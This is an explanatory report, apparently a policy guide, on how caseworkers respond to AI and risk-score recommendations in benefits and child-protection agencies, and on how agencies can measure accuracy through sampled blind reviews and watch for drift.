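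All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time. The tool sped up some of the quickest claims, but on complicated ones adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing the draft. Users may remember how quickly a draft appeared and forget how long they spent fixing it, so an agency should not treat a satisfaction survey as evidence that a tool works.

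Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of either automation bias or under-reliance. Adjudicators left the models' drafts unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded them 1 percent. Reviewers judged that the adjudicators' edits improved the drafts.

This is encouraging, but editing a draft is easier than noticing what it lacks. In the pay-cut claim described earlier, an adjudicator could improve the wording of six suggested questions without noticing that none covers whether the worker objected. The trial did not measure how often this happened. Reviewers only said which of two drafts was better, so an omission that both drafts shared would not have counted against either. Because the trial stopped before anyone answered the questions, it also can't show whether the tool would have led to fewer wrong decisions.

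The tool may help weaker adjudicators. Two of the eight adjudicators said that it often showed them topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' drafts below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, and about as highly when they used it. Two people are too few to establish this effect, but it would be worth testing on new hires.

### Wrong risk scores in child protection

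When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a child-protection agency has to decide whether to investigate the family. That decision is partly a prediction about the child's future, whereas a benefits caseworker mostly applies rules to facts about the past and present. Still, research on child-protection decisions shows how experienced staff respond to wrong recommendations in real cases.

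In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children in each report. If the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time after the tool was introduced in 2016, a technical fault fed it wrong data, often replacing a family's records with zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

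Workers sent an investigator in 66 percent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but in only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They compensated more for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and in around 30 percent of the others. Those investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent for the other cases in that range.

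"Wrong" here means the score differed from what the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the glitch provides no evidence on whether workers notice such errors.

The workers also may not have noticed the mistakes. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the danger themselves. If they relied partly on that judgment, they would investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, even if they never suspected the tool was wrong. Before the county had the tool, workers investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have labeled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent, so the tool influenced their decisions but did not replace their own judgment.

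Caseworkers at a benefits agency may not need to be good at spotting software errors, as long as they form their own view from evidence that the errors have not affected. This gave only partial protection in Allegheny, where workers still investigated most of the families that the tool had mislabeled, although some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons.

### Scores that help without being followed

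A randomized trial in a large Colorado county provides some of the strongest evidence that a tool can improve human decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied 4,681 children who appeared on 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams that decide whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years, but only for about half of the families, chosen at random. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of those cases.

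Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams seem to have chosen better among the families they knew about, since they had not investigated more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score summarized a family's history, which left more time to discuss recent changes at home.

The evidence for better outcomes is good but not overwhelming. The main measure, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the components of the index in advance, but not how to combine them. They also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this estimate comes from a simulation because letting the algorithm decide by itself was not legally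 or practically possible.

If these results hold up, the override rate is a poor measure of whether a tool is useful, because a team can benefit from seeing a score even when it doesn't follow it.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, had much less influence. They transcribed 41 team meetings that covered 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the score. Seeing a high score changed the decision in only two cases.

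Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between of little use. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score later entered foster care. This might have made a 12 more informative, but nobody discussed the percentages.

The researchers never saw workers question a score that agreed with the team's decision. When a score disagreed, the workers usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They argued, for example, that it gave too much weight to a family's past or lacked information about a recent divorce.

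Many of these objections were reasonable, because the tool did not use the details of the new report. But the habit is dangerous because it can leave the team's mistakes uncorrected. Everyone is reassured when the tool makes the same mistake as the team, and when only the team is mistaken, they may just discuss the tool's weaknesses instead of reconsidering their own view.

The order of the discussion may help explain why the two Colorado counties differ. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the team heard the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated. In Douglas County, the team reached an initial decision before seeing the score and had to be persuaded to change it. Asking caseworkers to decide before they see a recommendation is meant to guard against automation bias, but it may also make them less willing to learn from the recommendation.

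This comparison is only suggestive. The Douglas County recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, and some workers admitted they had not read the training materials. A few hundred cases could also be too few to detect an influence that appears across several thousand. An agency could answer the question for its own tool by randomly varying when caseworkers see the recommendation.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

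Caseworkers may also accept a wrong recommendation more readily about some people than about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They tested for automation bias by comparing how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They also tested for "selective adherence," the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

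The experiments found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. This doesn't show that people catch an algorithm's mistakes, because they may defer too much to both. In one experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants.

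That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade over time.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a more pessimistic result. In its experiment, professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The same difficulty would arise with benefits claims, because a caseworker who sees one denial at a time cannot tell that the tool denies similar claims from another group less often. Finding that out requires comparing many claims, so an agency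 should not expect individual overrides to protect claimants from discrimination.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview. The profile determined what kinds of help a person could receive. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

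The low override rate in Poland doesn't prove that human oversight of algorithms is a formality, though critics often cite Poland as proof. Oversight may well have been a formality there, but the software may instead have been right nearly every time, as with the date calculator that VA raters rarely overrode.

In the Los Angeles experiment, the ideal override rate was 47 percent with the worst chatbot and zero with a perfect one, where every override lost the caseworker points. An agency that knows only how often its staff override a tool therefore can't tell whether they do so too rarely or too often.

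Still, a rate that low justifies an investigation. Sorting people by their prospects of finding work takes a lot of judgment, so it would be surprising if experienced staff sincerely agreed with the software more than 99 percent of the time.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these studies probably comes from what people could check the tool's output against. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question, the suggestion and their memory. Allegheny's hotline workers had the call and the family's records. The law students in the court study described earlier had the case file open, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

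The most valuable information is what the tool does not have. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a second study in Allegheny, is based on about 37 hours of observing and interviewing hotline workers and their supervisors. Their knowledge of circumstances that the model did not capture was one of the main influences on whether they relied on the score. An unemployment adjudicator gets such knowledge from phoning the employer, but a VA rater who reads only the automated summary does not get it.

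Expertise also matters, but years on the job are a poor measure of it, since experience was only weakly related to accuracy in Los Angeles. Caseworkers there also needed enough confidence to trust what they knew, because many who would have answered an easy question correctly on their own gave up the right answer when the chatbot contradicted it. Allegheny's workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well.

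Judging by the two Colorado adjudicators who gained the most, beginners may benefit most from a good recommendation, but they are probably also the least able to recognize a bad one. This is a problem for agencies that hire many new staff. It would make sense to have new caseworkers decide some claims without the tool during training, even though this is slower.

Time pressure makes checking less likely. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. Colorado's adjudicators had no backlog, which may be one reason they edited most of the drafts. A busy office might send out more of them unchanged. However, the Douglas County teams rarely reconsidered a decision even though they spent about 12 minutes on each report.

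Pressure from above can push caseworkers toward or away from following a recommendation. Kawakami and colleagues found that organizational pressures and incentives influenced how much workers relied on the score. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score." A caseworker with that worry may, out of caution, follow a recommendation she believes is wrong, and the agency would then wrongly conclude that she hadn't noticed a problem.

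Feedback is the influence an agency can most easily change. The Los Angeles caseworkers apparently were not told after each question whether the chatbot's suggestion had been right, so they had little chance to learn how accurate it was. Even years of using a tool won't teach staff this if nobody tells them about its mistakes. A caseworker who wrongly denies a claim on the tool's advice may never find out unless the claimant appeals.

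Feedback can also do harm, because people who see a tool repeat a mistake tend to rely on it less, even where it performs well. It is therefore better to tell caseworkers what kinds of claims the tool gets wrong than to report one alarming failure. Caseworkers who know that the tool often misses handwritten records can check for them, whereas a story about one terrible case may lead them to ignore the tool altogether.

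Finally, caseworkers are more likely to notice a mistake that looks implausible. The Allegheny fault often left parts of a family's history out of the score, so a worker could see a long record of earlier reports next to a surprisingly low score. The Los Angeles researchers chose plausible wrong answers, and caseworkers did much worse. If a VA tool reads a blood pressure of 160 as 16, almost any rater will notice, but if it reads 160 as 130, she will probably accept the number unless she opens the original page.

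## How can an agency measure accuracy when the right answer is unknown?

The researchers in Los Angeles had an answer key for their test questions, but an agency has none for live claims. Deciding every claim twice would be too expensive, so agencies re-examine a sample and use the results to estimate the accuracy of the other decisions.

### Four possible results

Suppose a tool recommends granting or denying each of 10,000 claims. It is wrong about 1,000 of them, and caseworkers override 500 recommendations. Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the caseworker accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible results. The table shows how the claims could divide among these results at two agencies.

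| | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendation, accepted | 8,800 | 8,550 |
| Wrong recommendation, accepted | 700 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendation, overridden (corrective override) | 300 | 50 |
| Right recommendation, overridden (mistaken override) | 200 | 450 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 5% |
| Final decisions that are right | 91% | 86% |

Without overrides, both agencies would have been right 90 percent of the time. Agency A's caseworkers raised accuracy by one percentage point, while Agency B's lowered it by four. Agency B's detection rate is the same as its override rate, as would happen if its caseworkers chose which recommendations to override at random.

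The general relation is simple:

Final accuracy = tool's accuracy + (corrective overrides − mistaken overrides) ÷ all recommendations

The share of claims in which the caseworker's final decision differs from the AI recommendation is one kind of recommendation-outcome gap, but it is the same as the override rate. Agencies may be tempted to use it to measure accuracy because they already have the data. An agency could report that staff agree with the tool 95 percent of the time even though the recommendation differs from the reference decision in 10 percent of claims. No agency can calculate that second figure without reference decisions.

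Real claims often have more than two possible decisions. A VA rater who rightly rejects a proposed rating of 30 percent might choose 50 when the correct rating is 40. This is a fifth result, in which the caseworker replaces a wrong recommendation with another wrong decision. An agency should count it separately because both the tool and the caseworker made a mistake. It should also separate wrongful denials from overpayments, because Agency A's accuracy would be 91 percent whether its 700 accepted errors were all denials or all overpayments.

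### Filling in the table from a sample

Agency A knows from its log that caseworkers accepted 9,500 recommendations and overrode 500. It doesn't know how many recommendations in each group were right. Suppose it draws a random sample from each group and has specialists decide those claims again.

| | Claims | Reviewed | Wrong decisions found | Estimated wrong decisions in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
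| Accepted | 9,500 | 400 | 29 | 690, give or take 240 |
| Overridden | 500 | 200 | 80 | 200, give or take 26 |

The 29 errors are 7.25 percent of the accepted claims reviewed, and 7.25 percent of 9,500 is about 690. Another random sample would have produced a slightly different number, so the estimate needs a margin of error. For 95 percent confidence, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.0725 × 0.9275 ÷ 400) = 0.025

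The margin of error is 2.5 percentage points, or about 240 claims, so the true number of accepted errors probably lies between 450 and 930. The margin for overrides is much smaller because the group is small and the sample covers two-fifths of it.

Adding the groups gives about 890 wrong decisions, or 91 percent accuracy, give or take 2.4 points. The agency can also estimate the detection rate. The other 120 overrides in the sample corrected wrong recommendations, which implies 300 such corrections in the whole group. That is 30 percent of the 990 wrong recommendations. This estimate is rougher, with a plausible range of about 24 to 40 percent.

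The agency has to weight each group by its share of all claims. If it pooled its 600 reviews without weighting them, it would find 109 wrong decisions and estimate its accuracy at 82 percent. That estimate would be too low, because overrides make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the claims. The VA made a similar mistake for years. According to GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), the VA reviewed the same number of claims from each regional office and did not adjust its accuracy estimates for the offices' different workloads.

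A review of overrides alone, like the one the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) carried out, can't find wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted. At Agency A, it would miss 700 of the 900 wrong decisions.

A review of overrides can still show whether caseworkers improve on the tool, because only overrides can make final decisions more or less accurate than the tool's recommendations. At Agency A, the sample implies 300 corrective and 200 mistaken overrides, a net gain of 100 correct decisions, give or take about 50. An agency with very little money for reviews could start by reviewing only overrides, as long as it didn't present the result as a measure of its overall accuracy.

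Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted claims. To halve the margin of 240, the agency would have to review 1,600 of them instead of 400. It may do better to review more of the claims where mistakes would do the most harm, such as denials that caseworkers accepted, and then weight the results.

### Hiding the recommendation from the reviewer

All these estimates depend on the reviewer getting the right answer. The best way to make that likely is a blind re-examination, in which the reviewer starts from the original documents and records a decision before seeing the recommendation, the tool's summary or the caseworker's decision.

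A reviewer who sees the recommendation may repeat its error, just as a caseworker can. Suppose Agency A's reviewers see every recommendation and agree with two-fifths of the wrong ones. They would count 600 wrong recommendations instead of 1,000, so the tool would appear 94 percent accurate. They would also mark 120 of the 300 corrective overrides as mistaken. The agency would then count 180 corrective overrides and 320 mistaken ones, and its managers might tell caseworkers to stop overriding the tool, even though their overrides make decisions more accurate overall.

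Hiding the caseworker's decision matters for a similar reason, since reviewers may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt.

Blind review doesn't supply facts that nobody collected, such as whether the worker in the Colorado pay-cut claim objected. The reviewer needs to be able to answer "cannot decide", and preferably to phone the worker. If she learns something new, it is fair to judge the caseworker only on the evidence available on the day of the decision, but the evidence available now is better for judging whether the claimant received the right benefit. Both judgments are worth recording.

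Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly faulted only 2 percent of Agency A's 9,100 correct decisions, they would add about 180 false errors to the 900 real ones. An agency can estimate how often reviewers err by having two of them check some of the same claims separately and a third settle disagreements. The VA's two conflicting reviews of evaluation-builder overrides, described earlier, show how much trained reviewers can disagree.

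At an hour per claim, 600 blind reviews would take one specialist about 15 weeks. Agencies that find this too expensive often rely on checks they already run, but these were designed for other purposes, and each leaves out something different.

| Source of the reference decision | What it covers | What it tends to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind re-examination | A random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations | Facts missing from the file, unless the reviewer investigates |
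| VA quality review | A sample of decided disability claims | Evidence that nobody gathered; whether the tool or the rater made the mistake |
| Food-assistance quality control | Separate samples of paid cases and of denials | People who gave up before a decision |
| Unemployment Benefit Accuracy Measurement | New investigations of sampled payments and denials | Claims without a formal decision; many claimants' own accounts |
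| Appeals | Decisions that someone disputes | People who don't appeal; most wrong grants |

### What the VA's 94 percent counts

The VA says its claims accuracy has reached 94.02 percent, the highest 12-month rate in two years (MeriTalk, April 2026). This does not mean that 94 in 100 veterans receive a correct decision.

The rate is the share of issues decided correctly, not the share of claims, and an issue is usually one medical condition within a claim. If a veteran files a claim for asthma, a bad knee and hearing loss, and the VA gets only the knee wrong, two of the three issues are right but the veteran still has a wrong decision. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that Devlin, the senior benefits official, gave a nearly identical figure of 93.95 percent and called it "issue-based".

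Around 2025, the Veterans Benefits Administration published 12-month accuracy rates of 93.06 percent by issue and 81.11 percent by claim. If a typical claim had three issues and the errors were independent, an issue rate of 93 percent would produce a claim rate of about 80 percent (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93). The issue rate is more useful for checking a tool that makes a recommendation about each condition, while the claim rate is closer to what a veteran wants to know.

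GovCIO Media credits AI-assisted tools with the improvement, but the national rate doesn't isolate their effect. It combines claims on which the tools worked well, badly or not at all, and a change of about one point could have come from training, easier claims or a different mix of conditions. Representative Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, told the same hearing that Congress needed to know whether decisions were "accurate, durable, and fair". To measure the tools' effect, the VA would have to compare similar claims processed with and without them, ideally assigning claims to each group at random.

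A high average accuracy rate can also hide frequent errors in one type of decision. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases (34 percent) in which the VA reduced a veteran's compensation or proposed to do so. VA OIG counted cases with any error, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 94 percent. These cases equal less than 1 percent of the 3 million claims the VA completed in fiscal year 2025, so even a 34 percent error rate among them would change a national average by only about a third of a percentage point.

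A single error rate also doesn't show who loses money from the errors. VA OIG (2024) told Congress about a review of extra compensation for veterans whose disabilities keep them from working. The review estimated that errors had underpaid veterans by $84.7 million and overpaid them by at least $9.8 million. An agency that looked only for overpayments would have missed most of the estimated dollar errors.

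The VA's own reviewers, who work in a national program called the Systematic Technical Accuracy Review (STAR), may miss errors. Testimony by The American Legion (2010), a veterans' organization, describes an audit in which the inspector general compared STAR's results with its own. The VA had reported 87 percent accuracy for the year ending in February 2008, and the auditors projected that it had understated the error rate by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 88,000 claims. That audit is old, but VA OIG's *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020) still criticized the program.

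In the separate reviews of individual employees, VA OIG found that managers in regional offices had overturned valid error findings on their own judgment, against VA procedures, which raised their employees' accuracy rates. A specialist outside the office should settle such disputes, and the agency should keep both the original and revised findings.

### Two error rates in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance program, has a much larger quality control system. Each month, states review one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs the program. FOX 4's *USDA* reports that 50,000 case files are reviewed for payment errors each year. Federal staff then recheck about half of them.

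The payment error rate, calculated from the sample of paid households, is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefits paid. USDA (2026) announced a rate of 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025. APHSA (2026), an association of state human services agencies, points out that the rate excludes wrongful denials. A state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group.

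A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers denials. It was 44.5 percent in fiscal year 2023. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice was unclear or late, or the state didn't follow the procedure. The decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

The 17 percent is the better guide to wrongful denials, although it may include some households that were ineligible for a reason other than the one the state gave. FRAC mistakenly treats rates above 50 percent in some states as the share of eligible people wrongly refused. Its claim that the denial rate is four times the payment rate also isn't meaningful, because the denial rate is a share of cases and the payment rate is a share of money.

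FRAC's argument about what neither rate covers is stronger. If an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state can record a proper denial for "failure to complete interview". Reviewers check whether the state sent a correct notice of the missed interview, but that doesn't show whether anyone answered the phone. This could affect many people. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* cites research in which one in three applicants were turned down because they did not complete the process, not because they were ineligible.

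Under a recent federal law, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. In 2018, Congress ended the bonuses that partly rewarded accurate denials. A state that judged AI tools by their effect on the payment error rate would therefore have a reason to prefer tools that recommend denial whenever the evidence is doubtful. When it tests a tool, the state should report payment errors and wrongful denials side by side.

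### Investigating unemployment claims again

In unemployment insurance, trained investigators for the Benefit Accuracy Measurement program reconstruct sampled payments and denials from information they verify themselves, rather than just rereading the file. Each state investigates at least 360 payments a year, and 150 denials of each of three kinds: those based on past wages, on how the job ended, and on whether the worker is available and looking for work.

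*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a worker advocacy group's brief based on government data, reports that between 9 and 19 percent of all denials over the past ten years were improper. This is probably the best measure of wrongful denials in any of the American programs discussed here. The brief also shows why agencies should separate defects from wrong outcomes. In 2023, California made some error in 97 percent of its wage-based denials, but only 26 percent of those denials were improper. In most of the other denials with errors, the state had failed to check the worker's more recent wages properly, but those wages would have been too low to qualify anyway.

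The federal government also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the state corrected or an appeal reversed before the investigation. An agency should use the unadjusted rate to judge a recommendation, because the original denial was wrong even if it was later corrected. The adjusted rate is more useful for counting people who still don't have their money.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* acknowledges that the program has limits. When investigators review a denial, they check only the kind of issue the state relied on. If the state denied a worker for quitting, investigators don't check whether her wages were high enough to qualify, so some "improper" denials involve people who would have received nothing anyway. Investigators also often fail to reach the claimant, which is a serious gap when the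 dispute is over why someone quit. In the 2024 data, they had no claimant interview in half of the denials about how a job ended, compared with 19 percent of payments.

The U.S. Department of Labor specifies that the sampling plan covers only "formal, documented" denials, so a worker who abandoned a claim after a confusing automated question would never enter the sample.

Investigators and appeals officials sometimes disagree about the same claim, and the program has codes to record this. The published overpayment rate excludes cases where an investigator finds an overpayment and the appeals unit overrules it, but the improper denial rate includes denials that the investigator considers improper even if appeals officials disagree. Either convention is defensible, but the published rates depend partly on the government's choice.

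These samples are too small to test a tool on their own. If a state samples 150 denials a year and finds 15 percent improper, its estimate has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points in either direction. But the method is worth copying. An agency's specialists could judge a set of claims from the file, and investigators could contact the claimants and employers for some of the same claims to see whether the answers match. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project* (2000) used this design in five states, putting about 100 denials in each through both a field audit and a standard quality review.

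An agency could also easily report accuracy separately for simple and complex claims to help locate errors. Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* summarizes a study of unemployment insurance in which automation improved accuracy in simpler programs but could increase errors in more complex ones. States that automate may also differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

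### Why appeals are a poor sample

Appeal decisions are attractive as reference decisions because an independent official makes them at no extra cost to the agency. Appeals can expose a particular fault, as when the Board of Veterans' Appeals noticed discrepancies in an automated asthma summary, but they are much worse for estimating how common such faults are.

Suppose an agency denies 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal, and 25 win. The agency can't infer from this that half of all the denials were wrong. The number of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere from 25, if everyone with a good case appealed, to 975, if everyone who didn't appeal also had a good case.

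Health coverage offers an example, though the decisions are about approving treatment in advance. Patients rarely appeal refusals, but 47 percent of appeals in Medicaid managed care succeed, according to Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. People may appeal because they have a strong case, a lawyer, or enough money to wait. Those who are ill, confused or ashamed may not appeal, even if the agency owes them a benefit.

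Almost nobody appeals a payment that is too large. Unemployment insurance is a partial exception, because employers can challenge a decision to grant benefits. In other programs, an agency that relied on appeals would learn about wrongful denials but hardly anything about overpayments.

An appeal may also succeed because of new evidence, like the text message in the pay-cut example. The agency should record why an appeal succeeded before it counts the result against the caseworker or the tool.

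### Claims whose outcome nobody learns

Appeals are one example of what researchers call the selective labels problem. An agency often learns the true outcome, or "label," only for the claims that someone chose to investigate.

Suppose a fraud model flags 100 of 10,000 claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 40 of them. The agency knows that 40 percent of the flags were correct, but not what share of all fraud the model caught, because nobody investigated the other 9,900 claims. If 1 percent of those were fraudulent, the model caught 40 of about 139 fraudulent claims, or 29 percent. If only 0.1 percent were, it caught 40 of about 50, or 80 percent.

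Wrongful denials are also hard to detect. When a tool recommends a denial and the caseworker accepts it, the claimant usually doesn't pursue the claim further, and the agency's records show no sign of a mistake. The same is true when software marks an unemployment claim as simple and nobody interviews the claimant. The agency could then count thousands of these claims as correctly decided because nobody checked them.

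The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the claims the tool did not flag. This can take a lot of work when errors are rare. If investigators checked 300 unflagged claims and found no fraud, the true rate among such claims could still be as high as 1 percent, so both answers in the fraud example would remain possible.

Benefits agencies are better placed to measure accuracy than child-protection agencies. When hotline workers decide to investigate a family, the investigation may change what happens to the child, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A benefits investigator can still ask whether a worker objected to a pay cut, because that is a fact about the past, which the investigation cannot change. She should ask soon, because people move, employers close and memories fade.

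### The automatic death-benefit grants

The VA Office of Inspector General's April 2026 review of automatic death-benefit grants shows how much the result depends on what reviewers check. Software made all of the estimated 8,100 decisions in the 12 months the review covered, so there were no overrides to study.

Early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in grants where high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, so the reviewers drew 80 of those grants and 80 involving other causes. They then weighted the results so that each blood pressure case represented about 13 decisions and each of the others about 94.

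They found payment errors in nine of the 160 cases. The software had, for example, granted benefits for a death unrelated to military service, failed to check that the claimant was eligible, or chosen the wrong start date. The inspector general's headline figures, at least 2 percent of grants and $2.7 million, are deliberately cautious minimums. The central estimates are 418 decisions with errors, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million. Because the sample contained only nine errors, the 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 124 to 713 decisions.

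The VA complained that the report did not explain why blood pressure claims were more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it had never concluded that they were. The published totals support this reply because they are consistent with nearly equal numbers of payment errors: five among the 80 blood pressure cases and four among the other 80.

Nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect. None of the 160 sampled decisions listed the evidence properly, as required, and most listed only the death certificate. The reviewers estimated that at least 7,000 notices also omitted the findings in the claimant's favor. That omission can matter because such findings bind the VA if the survivor makes another claim.

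Other defects were much less important. About 6,500 decisions had an internal summary sheet with information in the wrong order. Nearly all lacked the long explanation that the VA's manual required, but staff said human claims processors often left it out too. After seeing the preliminary findings in March 2025, the VA removed that requirement for all survivors' benefits. A short explanation that counted as a defect in February would pass in April, so an agency that reports accuracy over time has to say when the standard changed.

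The VA had been checking the automatic grants with a weaker checklist than it used for claims decided by staff. The checklist for manual claims covers the summary of evidence, how staff developed the claim, and the decision. The checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software had misread data, failed to follow its rules, or made a wrong decision because of a defect. A letter could therefore pass even if the rules themselves left evidence out of it.

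The VA agreed to revise the checklist but argued that it should never be identical to the manual one, because the manual one checks for human inconsistency that software doesn't have. This is reasonable, since reviewers don't need to check the same standard paragraph in a thousand letters, as long as someone checks it against the law once and again whenever the rules change.

A VA analyst had reported in April 2020, just before the automation began, that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The VA closed the report that month because it considered that the decision and the letter together listed enough evidence. It still maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law, although it plans to add dates and update the favorable findings by October 31, 2026. A larger sample would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over what a correct decision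 must contain.

The review also covered only grants, so the results don't show how many survivors waited for a person to approve a claim that the software should have passed. The reviewers did not examine a matching sample of grants by staff, so the results don't show whether staff would have had a lower payment error rate than the software's 5 percent. The VA could make this comparison by drawing 160 manual grants from the same period and judging both groups with the same checklist.

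## How does an agency detect that a tool is getting worse?

An accuracy estimate describes the claims an agency decided in one period. The same tool can become less accurate a year later, even if nobody has changed it, because of drift, which is a change over time in claims, rules or their relation to outcomes that affects the tool's accuracy. A bad software update can harm claimants in the same way, so an agency has to watch for both.

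### What can change

A recession changes who applies for unemployment benefits. A model trained on claims from a good year may have seen few workers with severance pay or reduced hours, and may handle their claims badly when thousands arrive at once.

A new rule can make a tool wrong overnight, even if claimants' circumstances haven't changed. Suppose Congress requires the VA to presume that military service caused a certain lung disease, as the PACT Act did for many conditions linked to toxic exposure. A tool that still looks for a doctor's opinion linking the disease to service will mark claims without one as unsupported, even though the law no longer requires it.

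Forms and data can also change while the claimants and the law stay the same. If a state redesigns its food assistance form to ask for weekly instead of monthly income, software that nobody updated may read $500 a week as $500 a month and recommend too large a benefit.

The tool changes when a vendor installs a new model version or someone edits a setting, and head office may not hear about every edit. For the US Department of Agriculture study *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*, Thorn, Baier and colleagues (2025) surveyed state agencies about tools that flag food-assistance cases likely to contain a payment error. Of the 15 agencies that used one, 11 let local offices adjust it. In Wisconsin, one group of offices could flag cases above $100 a month while another used $200. A sudden rise in flags could just be the result of someone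 lowering a threshold.

Staff behavior affects the override rate even when the tool stays the same. Caseworkers may accept more recommendations after a quota goes up, and fewer for a few months after a newspaper story about a wrongful denial.

Several of these changes can happen at once. *More than 167,000 Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Detroit Free Press, 2026) reports that Michigan's food-assistance enrollment fell by nearly 12 percent between June 2025 and August 2026, and that policy experts attribute the drop largely to new work rules and paperwork. The state introduced an AI tool for checking cases during the same period. Comparing Michigan's error rates before and after the tool's introduction would mix the effects of the tool, the rules and the smaller caseload.

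### Early and late signals

The signals that arrive first tend to say the least about accuracy.

| Signal | When it arrives | What can move it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of incoming claims | Same day | Different claimants, new forms, faulty data | Changed rules; whether recommendations are right |
| Override rate | Same day | Better or worse recommendations; staff habits | Wrong recommendations that staff accept |
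| Errors found in quality review | Weeks or months | Accuracy; the reviewers' standard | Small changes, unless the sample is large |
| Appeal reversals | Months or years | Wrongful denials; who appeals; new evidence | Most wrong grants; people who don't appeal |

The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, measures how far the mix of claims has moved from an earlier baseline. The agency sorts claims into categories and compares each category's current share (a) with its baseline share (e):

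PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose a recession changes the reasons people give for losing their jobs.

| Reason | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laid off | 50% | 70% | 0.20 × ln(1.4) = 0.067 |
| Quit | 30% | 18% | −0.12 × ln(0.6) = 0.061 |
| Fired | 20% | 12% | −0.08 × ln(0.6) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

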